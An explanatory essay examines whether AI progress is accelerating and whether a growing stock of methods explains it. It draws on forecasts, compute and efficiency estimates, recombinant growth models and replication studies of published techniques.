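# Is AI progress accelerating, and does a growing stock of methods explain it?

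## The question and the claims it contains

In debates about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters often claim that progress is accelerating because researchers have more and more methods to build on. This *toolkit* consists of algorithms, network designs (architectures), training recipes, mathematical results and experimental know-how. The opposing view is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so progress should slow once those run out.

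The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes plausible paths for AI progress to 2030 that range from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and finds little consensus among experts on which is most likely. It also describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median estimate of 20%, while superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%.

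Newer evidence comes from METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models. According to passages of the assessment quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the conclusions only in part.

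### Three claims in one

The idea that AI speeds up because its methods pile up contains three claims:

- The toolkit is growing: researchers have more working methods than they had a few years ago.
- Progress has sped up: AI improves at a higher rate than before.
- The growth of the toolkit causes the speed-up.

Evidence for one of these claims is usually not evidence for the others. The stock of methods can grow without adding much to AI progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tested a range of innovations experimentally and found that most gave small savings in compute, less than tenfold taken together. Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with methods, such as companies buying more chips.

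METR and Tadepalli (2026) agree that Anthropic has accelerated but disagree about why. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli reports that METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand the computing power for its experiments at the same time. The causal claim is also ambiguous, because an AI coding assistant is itself a product of the stock of methods. Methods might speed up research directly, by making the next method easier to find, or indirectly, through AI systems that do some of the finding, and evidence for the indirect effect is not evidence for the direct one.

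### What training involves and what a method changes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text. The network predicts each fragment from the ones before it, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

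In post-training, the next stage, developers may train the model further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A *reasoning model* is trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

*Compute* means the number of calculations used in training, running or experimenting on models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a common approximation for pre-training, in which compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments. A network with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶.

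More compute generally gives a better model. A good new method achieves the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures this gain as the reduction in compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If a method cuts that compute to a third, the gain is threefold.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured such a gain for image recognition. They counted the calculations needed to train later designs to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match that accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many calculations on each pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet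 but more than twice as many calculations on each, for a net gain of about fourfold.

The figure of 44 has two weaknesses. AlexNet had nearly reached the bar after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The bar also dates from 2012, and a saving on something AI could already do then may be a poor guide to how much methods contribute at the *frontier*, meaning the best models of the day. Hernandez and Brown thought their approach understated progress for this reason.

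### Steady progress, acceleration and jumps

*Acceleration* is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the value of some quantity, and the number in brackets is how many times it has doubled since the start, which is its position on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Doubles every year | Same, with an extra fourfold jump in year 3 | Doubles until year 2, then quadruples every year |
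|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 2 | 4 (2) | 4 (2) | 4 (2) |
| 3 | 8 (3) | 32 (5) | 16 (4) |
| 4 | 16 (4) | 64 (6) | 64 (6) |
| 5 | 32 (5) | 128 (7) | 256 (8) |

A quantity that starts at 1 unit and doubles every year gains 1 unit in the first year and 16 in the fifth, so it accelerates on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it rises by the same amount each year and does not accelerate. Both descriptions are correct. A steep curve on an ordinary scale therefore does not by itself show that the underlying process has changed.

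A jump differs from a lasting increase in pace. The quantity with the extra fourfold gain jumps once and then returns to its old pace, while the one that switches to quadrupling keeps its higher pace permanently. In year 4 the two have exactly the same value, so telling them apart at that point requires their earlier values as well. With only a few noisy observations, even those may not be enough.

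Real measures of AI raise the same difficulty. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to the evidence to late 2025 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on, the time horizon for software tasks at 80% success rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about 30 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. Six years at that pace is about ten doublings, or a factor of some 1,200. This growth looks explosive when plotted in minutes but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Acceleration on the logarithmic scale would mean that the doubling time got shorter.

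The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is another measure of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks (standard tests) to give each AI model a single score. A point on the index has no natural meaning, unlike a minute, because its size depends on that statistical model. A speed-up in ECI points therefore doesn't establish that underlying ability sped up by the same factor, which is much harder to determine.

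Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows why it is useful to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. On three of the four measures it examines, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upward throughout also predicted the data well, so the exact shape remains open.

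The original claim that progress is getting "faster and faster" requires a rate that keeps rising, not a single switch to a higher rate. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. By this measure, progress sped up once and has since continued at a steady rate. But a straight line with one *breakpoint* (the date at which its slope changes) is a simplification, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

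A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. An average over many benchmarks or research fields can accelerate in the same way.

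### Putting compute and methods on one scale

More compute allows more calculations and better methods make each one achieve more, so the gains multiply. *Effective compute* is training compute times algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency rose 25-fold, making effective compute 7.5 million times larger. They called the estimate speculative because it applies an efficiency gain from image recognition to all the largest experiments.

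Products are awkward when one wants to know how much each factor contributed. Logarithms turn them into sums:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

So the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of compute plus the growth rate of efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.8-fold a year. At these rates, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. In powers of ten, compute adds 0.70 a year and methods add 0.45, so methods account for a little under two fifths of the growth. That share is uncertain because the same 2024 research is consistent with annual efficiency gains from twofold to sixfold, which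 would put the share between 30% and 53%.

Effective compute accelerates only if at least one of the two rates in the sum rises. Methods that improve at a steady 2.8-fold a year make progress faster than it would be without them, but they don't make it accelerate. For better methods to explain a speed-up in effective compute, efficiency has to be growing faster than it used to. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This suggests that efficiency grew faster, though it doesn't explain why.

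The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that a method yields the same proportional saving in small and large models, which Epoch AI doubts in an issue of its newsletter on software progress. The second is that every saving comes from algorithms, although the same issue suggests that most of the gain probably comes from better training data. Knowing how to filter and generate data is part of the stock of methods too, but a company can also buy more of the data.

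### Why methods might multiply, and why they might run out

The case for acceleration starts with the way methods build on one another. Reasoning models needed both reinforcement learning and pre-trained networks good enough for it to work on. The image networks are a smaller example. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to a combination of several ideas. When they tried to train ShuffleNet, one of the efficient designs, without an older technique called batch normalisation, it failed to learn, though they made only a few attempts and suspected that careful initialisation would have solved the problem. If new methods are often combinations of old ones, a larger stock offers more combinations to try, and advances may come faster. AI that helps with research would speed up progress further.

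The opposing argument is that researchers first try promising ideas that are easy to test. The remaining ideas are harder or need larger experiments, so each further advance takes more work. On this view, a long list of past successes means that many of the easier discoveries have already been made.

These positions look like opposites, but they can both be true. A useful way to see it is to write the rate of progress as a product:

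rate of progress = research input × research productivity

*Research input* is researchers' labour together with the compute for their experiments, and *research productivity* is how much progress each unit of input yields. Suppose productivity halves every two years because the easy ideas are gone. If input doubles every two years, progress holds steady. If input doubles every year, the rate of progress rises by about 41% a year, even though each advance takes more input than the one before. Computer chips followed the steady pattern. By around the early 2010s, keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to figures from Bloom and colleagues quoted by Hernandez and Brown.

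Progress can therefore accelerate even while the cost per idea rises. If growing budgets account for the whole speed-up, the growing stock of methods does not explain it. The balance can also shift once AI supplies part of the research input, because AI progress then increases that input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. From what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they concluded that it is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

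The claims depend on each other, which suggests an order for testing them. Theory comes first, because models of how methods combine differ on whether a larger toolkit should speed up progress. The second question is whether the stock of methods that work has grown along with the stock of papers. The third is whether capability measures show a speed-up at all. If they do, the next step is to divide the gains between methods and compute, and to look for causes: what mathematics contributed, whether new ideas take more resources to find than they used to, and how much of the research AI tools now speed up. The case for a slowdown comes after these and has to pass the same tests.

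## What theory predicts when methods multiply

Growth economists have formalized the argument that a larger stock of methods speeds up progress. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to produce better ones. Each successful new idea can then be combined with others to produce more.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of methods. N methods make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 20 methods give 190 pairs and 40 give 780. Methods can also combine in threes, fours and larger groups. If a training recipe can include or leave out each method, N methods allow 2ᴺ recipes, which is about a million for 20 methods and about a trillion for 40. Doubling the number of methods roughly quadruples the number of pairs and squares the number of recipes. If the number of methods itself grows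 exponentially, the number of recipes eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential.

Combining methods only in pairs can also produce explosive growth if every success joins the stock. Suppose every pair works. Four methods make six pairs, so the next round starts with ten methods. Those ten make 39 untried pairs, which brings the total to 49, and two rounds later it is nearly 700,000.

Most real combinations fail, so whether growth takes off depends on both the failure rate and the size of the stock. A new method makes one new pair with each method already in the stock. If one pair in 100 works and the stock is 20, a new method leads to only 0.2 further methods on average, and the chain dies out. With a stock of 200, it leads to two, and growth takes off. The take-off can be hard to predict. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a worked example of Weitzman's process in which the number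 of ideas grows roughly exponentially through the fifth period, and an explosion is under way by the sixth.

### The testing bottleneck

In theory, a growing stock of methods can speed up discovery, but only if researchers can try combinations of them. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by how many potential ideas we can generate than by how many we can turn into something usable.

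*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) models the chance that a combination becomes useful as depending on how much researchers spend on it. If researchers divide 1,000 hours evenly among the 190 possible pairs of 20 methods, each pair gets just over five hours. With 80 methods, there are 3,160 pairs, and each gets about 19 minutes.

Having more combinations to choose from helps at first, because the fifth hour spent on one pair usually achieves less than the first hour spent on another. But once combinations are plentiful, each one's chance of success is roughly proportional to what is spent on it. Spreading the same budget over twice as many combinations then halves the chance for each and leaves the number of successes unchanged. The number of new ideas therefore depends on the research budget and not on the number of combinations. The economy in Weitzman's model still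 grows at a steady exponential rate, because knowledge raises output and a fixed share of output pays for research.

### What the best find is worth

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, but an AI developer mostly cares how good its best recipe is. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled research as repeated random draws from a distribution of possible techniques, where the best ones found so far form the technological frontier. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined this with Weitzman's idea by treating every combination of ingredients as a recipe with its own productivity. In his model, the economy uses the best recipe that researchers have evaluated. This fits AI fairly well, since a training run also combines many methods.

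Suppose researchers have tested K recipes and the results are independent. Before the next test, each of the K + 1 results is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/(K + 1), or about 1/K. Jones compares this to the chance that today's temperature breaks the record of the previous K days, if all days are alike. The chance of a record doesn't depend on how recipe quality is distributed. The same reasoning also gives the size of the best find, Z, which is roughly the value that a single recipe exceeds with probability 1/K.

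How fast Z grows depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the odds shrink for better and better results:

- With an exponential tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x/m), where m is the average draw. Setting this equal to 1/K gives Z ≈ m × ln K. Every tenfold increase in tests adds the same amount, about 2.3 times the average draw.
- With a Pareto tail, the chance is x^(−β), where a higher β means that very good results are rarer. Setting this equal to 1/K gives Z ≈ K^(1/β). Every tenfold increase in tests multiplies the best find by the same factor, which is about 3.2 if β is 2.

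After a million tests, the best find is about 14 times the average draw if the tail is exponential, and about 1,000 times if it is Pareto with a β of 2.

With both tails, records become harder to set as tests accumulate. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), the distribution of undiscovered techniques stays the same while the best known technique improves, so a constant flow of records takes an ever-growing research effort. For productivity to grow exponentially, each record must then be a constant percentage improvement on average, which Kortum shows requires a Pareto tail.

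Jones found a different route to exponential growth. If researchers evaluate all 2ᴺ recipes that can be made from N ingredients, the log of the number of recipes evaluated, ln K, is proportional to N. The productivity of the best recipe then rises in proportion to N, even if the distribution of recipe productivity has an exponential tail. So when the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity grows exponentially at the same rate.

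### Three cases with numbers

Whether progress accelerates depends on how many recipes researchers can test and on what a draw measures. A draw can measure a level of efficiency, so a recipe with a draw of 10 is ten times as efficient as one with a draw of 1. It can also measure a logarithmic gain, so a draw of 0.1 multiplies efficiency by e^0.1, or about 1.1.

The table below shows a toolkit that doubles each period, from 20 methods to 40 and then 80. Draws have an exponential tail and average 1 for levels and 0.1 for logarithmic gains. The last two columns both give the efficiency of the best recipe.

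| What researchers can test | Tests completed by each period | Best find, draws as levels | Best find, draws as logarithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets of the toolkit | 10⁶, 10¹², 10²⁴ | 13.9, 27.7, 55.5 | 4, 16, 256 |
| Pairs only | 190, 780, 3,160 | 5.2, 6.7, 8.1 | 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 |
| As many as a budget allows, with total tests growing tenfold per period | 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 6.9, 9.2, 11.5 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.2 |

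Progress accelerates on a logarithmic scale when the percentage gain rises from one period to the next. If draws are levels, the gain never rises. When researchers can test all subsets, efficiency doubles each period, so progress is steady. When they can test only pairs, the gain falls from 27% to 21%, and with the growing budget it falls from 33% to 25%.

If draws are logarithmic gains, testing all subsets does accelerate progress, with efficiency rising fourfold in one period and sixteenfold in the next. Progress is steady in the other two cases, at about 15% per period for pairs and 26% for the growing budget. The results are more favorable under this assumption because an exponential tail in logarithms is a Pareto tail in levels.

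Acceleration also depends on how the toolkit grows. If it gained 20 methods each period, going from 20 to 40 to 60, the best find would quadruple at a steady rate, from 4 to 16 to 64. So in these examples acceleration requires exhaustive testing, logarithmic gains and a toolkit that adds more methods each period than the last.

AI researchers usually measure savings as factors, such as a threefold cut in compute, so the logarithmic reading seems more natural. But the logarithms of these factors need not have an exponential tail. If they follow a normal distribution instead, very large gains are rarer. Jones shows that growth would still accelerate in that case if researchers could test every subset of methods. But if the number of tests they can run grows at a fixed rate, growth would slow down.

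The size of the toolkit plays no part in the budget case, as long as the supply of untested recipes doesn't run out. With logarithmic gains and an exponential tail, the formula is:

growth rate of efficiency = average logarithmic gain × growth rate of total tests

For progress to accelerate, the total number of tests has to grow at a rising rate. If the total grew a hundredfold per period instead of tenfold, efficiency would rise by 58% instead of 26%. If researchers ran the same 1,000 tests every period, the efficiency gain would fall to 7% in the second period and 4% in the third. A developer that buys more compute for experiments, or automates them, could therefore speed up progress without a larger stock of methods.

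### Searching without testing everything

No company can run a trillion training experiments, but it may not need to. Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Researchers can reject those without testing them, just as chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining most of the possibilities. If their judgement is good enough, they get much of the benefit of a huge search from a modest number of tests. This is a plausible defence of the all-subsets case, but it assumes that good combinations look promising before anyone tries them.

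Another way to search a huge space is to build up through useful intermediate steps. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated this with logic circuits. Their program began with a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it combined up to 12 existing components at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit came closer to performing one of these functions than any existing circuit, or did the same job more efficiently, the program kept it as a building block.

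With a short list of goals relevant to addition, the program built a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers within 64,000 steps. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions are possible with that circuit's number of inputs and outputs, so random sampling had no realistic chance of finding it. The program found it by keeping simpler circuits that were already useful. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal, a circuit that adds two bits and a carried digit, the program failed to produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size. The program worked best where complex solutions repeated the patterns of simpler ones, and it often failed to reach complex goals that lacked such patterns.

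The simulation also produced progress in bursts. *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from Arthur's book about the same work, describes long quiet periods that end when a key circuit appears. For example, the one-bit adder with a carry might arrive after 32,000 steps, and the 2-, 3-, and 4-bit adders soon afterwards. An observer who saw only the burst could mistake it for a lasting acceleration. New circuits also made old ones obsolete, so the number in use sometimes fell while the number ever invented kept growing. Similarly, a count of every method researchers have published would overstate the number still in use.

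These results apply only partly to AI research. The program could check exactly what each circuit did, and a run of about 250,000 steps took about 20 hours of machine time. Testing a training method takes far more computing, and the measurements are noisier. Arthur and Polak also wrote the list of goals themselves, whereas researchers often don't know which intermediate results will prove useful.

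### AI as a way to search

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models how AI could ease the bottleneck by helping researchers find relevant knowledge and by predicting which combinations are likely to work.

In the model, each researcher has access to a smaller share of knowledge as the total grows. If access grows with the square root of total knowledge, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100 but 100 out of 10,000. Someone with access to n ideas can form 2ⁿ combinations of them. A search parameter sets how strongly discoveries respond to the number of combinations. When the parameter is zero, discoveries are proportional to n, as if researchers changed one ingredient of a known recipe at a time. A researcher whose access goes from 20 ideas to 40 and then 80 makes about 14, 28 and 55 discoveries per period, in the model's units. When the parameter is 0.1,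 the same researcher makes 30, 150 and 2,550.

If the search parameter stayed above zero forever, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the parameter falls back towards zero as knowledge grows, because there are eventually too many combinations for any technology to search effectively. Under this assumption, AI that predicts good combinations speeds up growth for a time but doesn't change the long-run rate, while AI that improves access to knowledge also raises the long-run rate.

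That first result follows from the assumption, which Agrawal and colleagues adopt partly because unlimited growth would break any reasonable growth model. They don't measure how AI search performs as the number of combinations rises. Their model explains how AI could cause acceleration, but it can't show how long that would last.

### Methods that overlap, conflict or depend on scale

The best-of-K calculation treats recipes as independent draws. Real recipes share methods, and two that differ in only one of 20 will often perform alike, so a million recipes may amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. Jones leaves this problem to future research, though he expects similar results if the correlation decays quickly.

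Suppose instead that methods don't affect one another. Twenty methods that each raise efficiency by 10% together give a 6.7-fold gain, and 40 give a 45-fold gain. Researchers can test each method separately, so they need 20 tests rather than a million. Progress accelerates if researchers add more methods each year than the year before and the new ones are as good as the old. This explanation of acceleration is simpler because it doesn't need a combinatorial explosion.

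Overlap between methods weakens this route. Suppose two data filters each cut training compute by 30% by removing the same useless text. A developer who uses both still saves 30%, whereas two independent filters would save 51%. Methods can also conflict, for example if one needs a training setting at which another fails. Or one method can depend on another, as ShuffleNet seemed to depend on batch normalisation. Researchers then have to test combinations, and the bottleneck returns. Agrawal and colleagues describe such a problem as a "rugged" landscape, where a good combination is harder to find the more an ingredient's effect depends on the others.

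Researchers can run many tests on small models, but a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If a reliable test needs a large model and 1,000 times as much compute, the compute for 100,000 small tests is enough for only 100 large ones. In the logarithmic example above, the best find would then fall from 3.2 to 1.6.

The cost of a test may also rise as frontier models grow, so a research budget can grow much faster than the number of useful tests it funds. If the total budget rises tenfold per period and the cost per test rises fivefold, the number of tests only doubles. Efficiency in the same example then grows by 7% per period instead of 26%.

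### Observations that would tell the cases apart

The most direct evidence would be the number of new methods that beat the previous best. The Kth test sets a record with probability of about 1/K, so the expected number of records in a period is the rise in ln K, whatever the shape of the tail. In the table, researchers who can test all subsets set about 14 records between the first and second periods and 28 between the second and third. Those who can test only pairs set about 1.4 in each interval, and those with the growing budget set about 2.3. A rising number of records per period would suggest that testing is keeping pace with the growing number of combinations, but a test budget whose growth rate is rising would also produce this pattern.

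Jones applies this test to the wider economy. Kortum had emphasised that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a constant flow of records. Jones points out that total US patents, including those of foreign inventors, reached 390,000 in 2019. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over about a century. He concludes that the evidence favours the combinatorial model. The support is modest, because changes in patent law may have inflated the totals, the number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, and patents are only a rough stand-in for records.

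The size of the records would help to identify the tail. If draws are levels with an exponential tail, each record adds about the same absolute amount, so the percentage gain shrinks. An improvement of 1 is a 7% gain when the best recipe is at 14, but less than 2% when it is at 55. If draws are logarithmic gains with the same tail, the average percentage gain stays constant. Most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small savings, but all of these distributions predict that, so identifying the tail requires measuring the largest gains as well as the typical ones.

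Experiments that test methods separately and together would show how much the methods interact. If the joint gain equals the product of the separate gains, researchers can improve their recipes one method at a time, and the number of possible combinations matters little. A smaller joint gain means the methods overlap or conflict. Repeating the experiments with larger models would show whether results from small models reliably predict results at larger scale.

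The most useful way to check whether a growing toolkit causes acceleration is to compare the rate of progress with the number of informative tests. If progress speeds up while the number of tests stays on its earlier trend, researchers are getting more from each test, perhaps because they have better methods to combine or choose better among them. If progress speeds up only when researchers run many more tests, a larger experimental budget could explain the speedup even if the toolkit had stopped growing.

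## Checking whether the stock of working methods is growing

If the stock of methods is growing, the research literature should show it, and papers are the easiest thing to count. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of AI papers posted each month on arXiv, an online archive, doubled about every 23 months. Conferences have grown more slowly. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), a pace that doubles submissions about every four years. ICLR, another large conference, received 19,797 submissions for its 2026 meeting, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (2025), a forum post by a user called root.

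The growth looks slower still over several decades. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the annual numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years. These rates differ so much partly because they cover different periods and sets of papers. Some of the growth on arXiv probably came from researchers who had only recently started posting there.

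None of these is a count of working methods. A paper may apply a known method, present a new dataset or describe a method that doesn't work. AI also makes papers easier to write. In June 2026, NeurIPS (2026) required position papers to be substantially human-written, and the organisers warned that AI-written papers put peer review at risk. Submissions can therefore keep rising even if researchers aren't finding working methods any faster than before.

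### Why output grows more slowly than computing power

Computing power has doubled about every two years, five times as fast as papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the gap with a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponent α determines how strongly output responds to computing power. Economic theory predicts that if managers combine computers and people in the best proportions, a fraction α of the resulting income goes to the owners of the computers and the rest to the staff. In US research and development organisations, staff pay accounts for about 80% of the value produced, so α is about 0.2.

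With that exponent, doubling computing power raises output by only 15%, so output takes five doublings, or ten years, to double. This calculation holds the number of researchers constant, although doubling that number would raise output far more, by 74%. The full model includes the growth of both and accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% of the variation in patents. Those figures are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because series that all rise for decades tend to correlate with one another.

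Douglas and Verstyuk's model treats productivity as fluctuating around a fixed level, and it fits the data fairly well. More computers and more researchers can therefore explain most of the growth in output without a larger stock of methods, which is awkward for the idea that methods build on one another. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that productivity might be growing too.

Benchmark results have improved faster than the numbers of papers and patents have grown. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs, and it doubles every two and a half to three years. The index rises when a model sets a better score or when researchers introduce a new benchmark, so it partly measures how many benchmarks exist.

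More computing power could explain this faster growth as well. The main model assumes that AI takes a constant share of all computing, but that share has probably risen. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months between those years. Five doublings at that pace take two and a half years, which is close to what the index shows.

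### More papers but few new central ideas

A field can publish far more papers while the ideas it relies on barely change. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally papers share citations and how stable the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers is over time. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most-cited papers tend to remain the most cited, and new papers rarely disrupt existing work. Their explanation is that scholars are overloaded, so work that doesn't build on familiar ideas has trouble getting attention.

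The age of a field could also explain the pattern. Researchers in a young field may explore many directions until they find a productive one, which then attracts more researchers. Chu and Evans say they can't rule this out.

AI research shows a similar concentration. Krenn and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers and linked any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. Over time, a shrinking fraction of the concepts accounted for a growing fraction of the links, perhaps because a few methods such as deep learning came to dominate or because researchers settled on common terms. Fewer than 1% of all possible pairs were linked. The concepts include phrases like "real world", so most pairs wouldn't make a useful method, but researchers have still covered few of the possible combinations.

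Progress can be fast even when a field's central ideas are stable, since thousands of researchers can improve the same architecture. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), also argues that new tools can spread quickly if small labs can easily check that they work, and gives deep learning as an example. But in AI, many researchers have published improvements without checking them properly.

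### What happens when researchers re-test old claims

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing some of its weights. Several methods make networks much smaller with little or no loss of accuracy, but it is much less clear whether the newer methods beat the older ones. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, and even the most common pairing of dataset and architecture appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one.

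In the comparisons that were possible, later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones, and some were not new. A well-known 2015 method removed the weights closest to zero, which another researcher had already proposed in 1989, so counting both papers would count the same method twice. In a follow-up paper, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), Wang, Qin and colleagues found that several papers had used badly chosen training settings, which further distorted the comparisons.

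*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) found that papers on metric learning had inflated their gains. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can search for matches. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of an old method, contrastive loss, or to improve on another, triplet loss, by nearly half. Most of these gains disappeared under equal conditions. Researchers had often copied low scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods well. According to a summary in *Hotel Recognition via Latent Image Embedding* (2021), they had also combined their own methods with newer networks, tuned settings on the test data and used flawed measures of accuracy.

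A news article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes similar findings in other fields. According to a 2019 analysis of search algorithms, the best results dated from 2009. In another analysis, researchers re-tested seven neural networks that recommend films or products. Six did no better than simpler, older methods once the older methods were properly tuned.

These fields are fairly small, and researchers may have chosen to examine them because progress there looked doubtful. Re-tests of methods for training language models are more relevant to progress at the frontier.

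### Changes to the Transformer

Most language models use an architecture called the Transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few proposed changes to the Transformer had caught on. They rebuilt the changes in one codebase and trained each version with the same settings, starting from a baseline with 223 million weights. To check for mistakes, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

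Of the 51 variants in the paper's main results, 15 ended pre-training with a lower loss (prediction error) than the baseline. Four of those improved on the baseline's loss of 1.838 by 0.01 or less, which is a small margin given that the loss varied by about 0.005 across short repeated runs of the baseline. Several of the variants with larger improvements had many more weights or ran more slowly. Others came from researchers who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the code.

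Because fixed settings may have put the new methods at a disadvantage, Narang and colleagues tried 25 more configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. This lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at the same point.

Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 changes, nearly all outside the earlier set, on a model with 1.2 billion weights. It compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Six changes beat the baseline by more than the normal variation between runs, seven made no clear difference and six lowered the score.

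But even if none of the changes worked, 19 independent tests would have a 62% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% threshold by luck. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. They then tried a larger model with 3 billion weights, and training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts.

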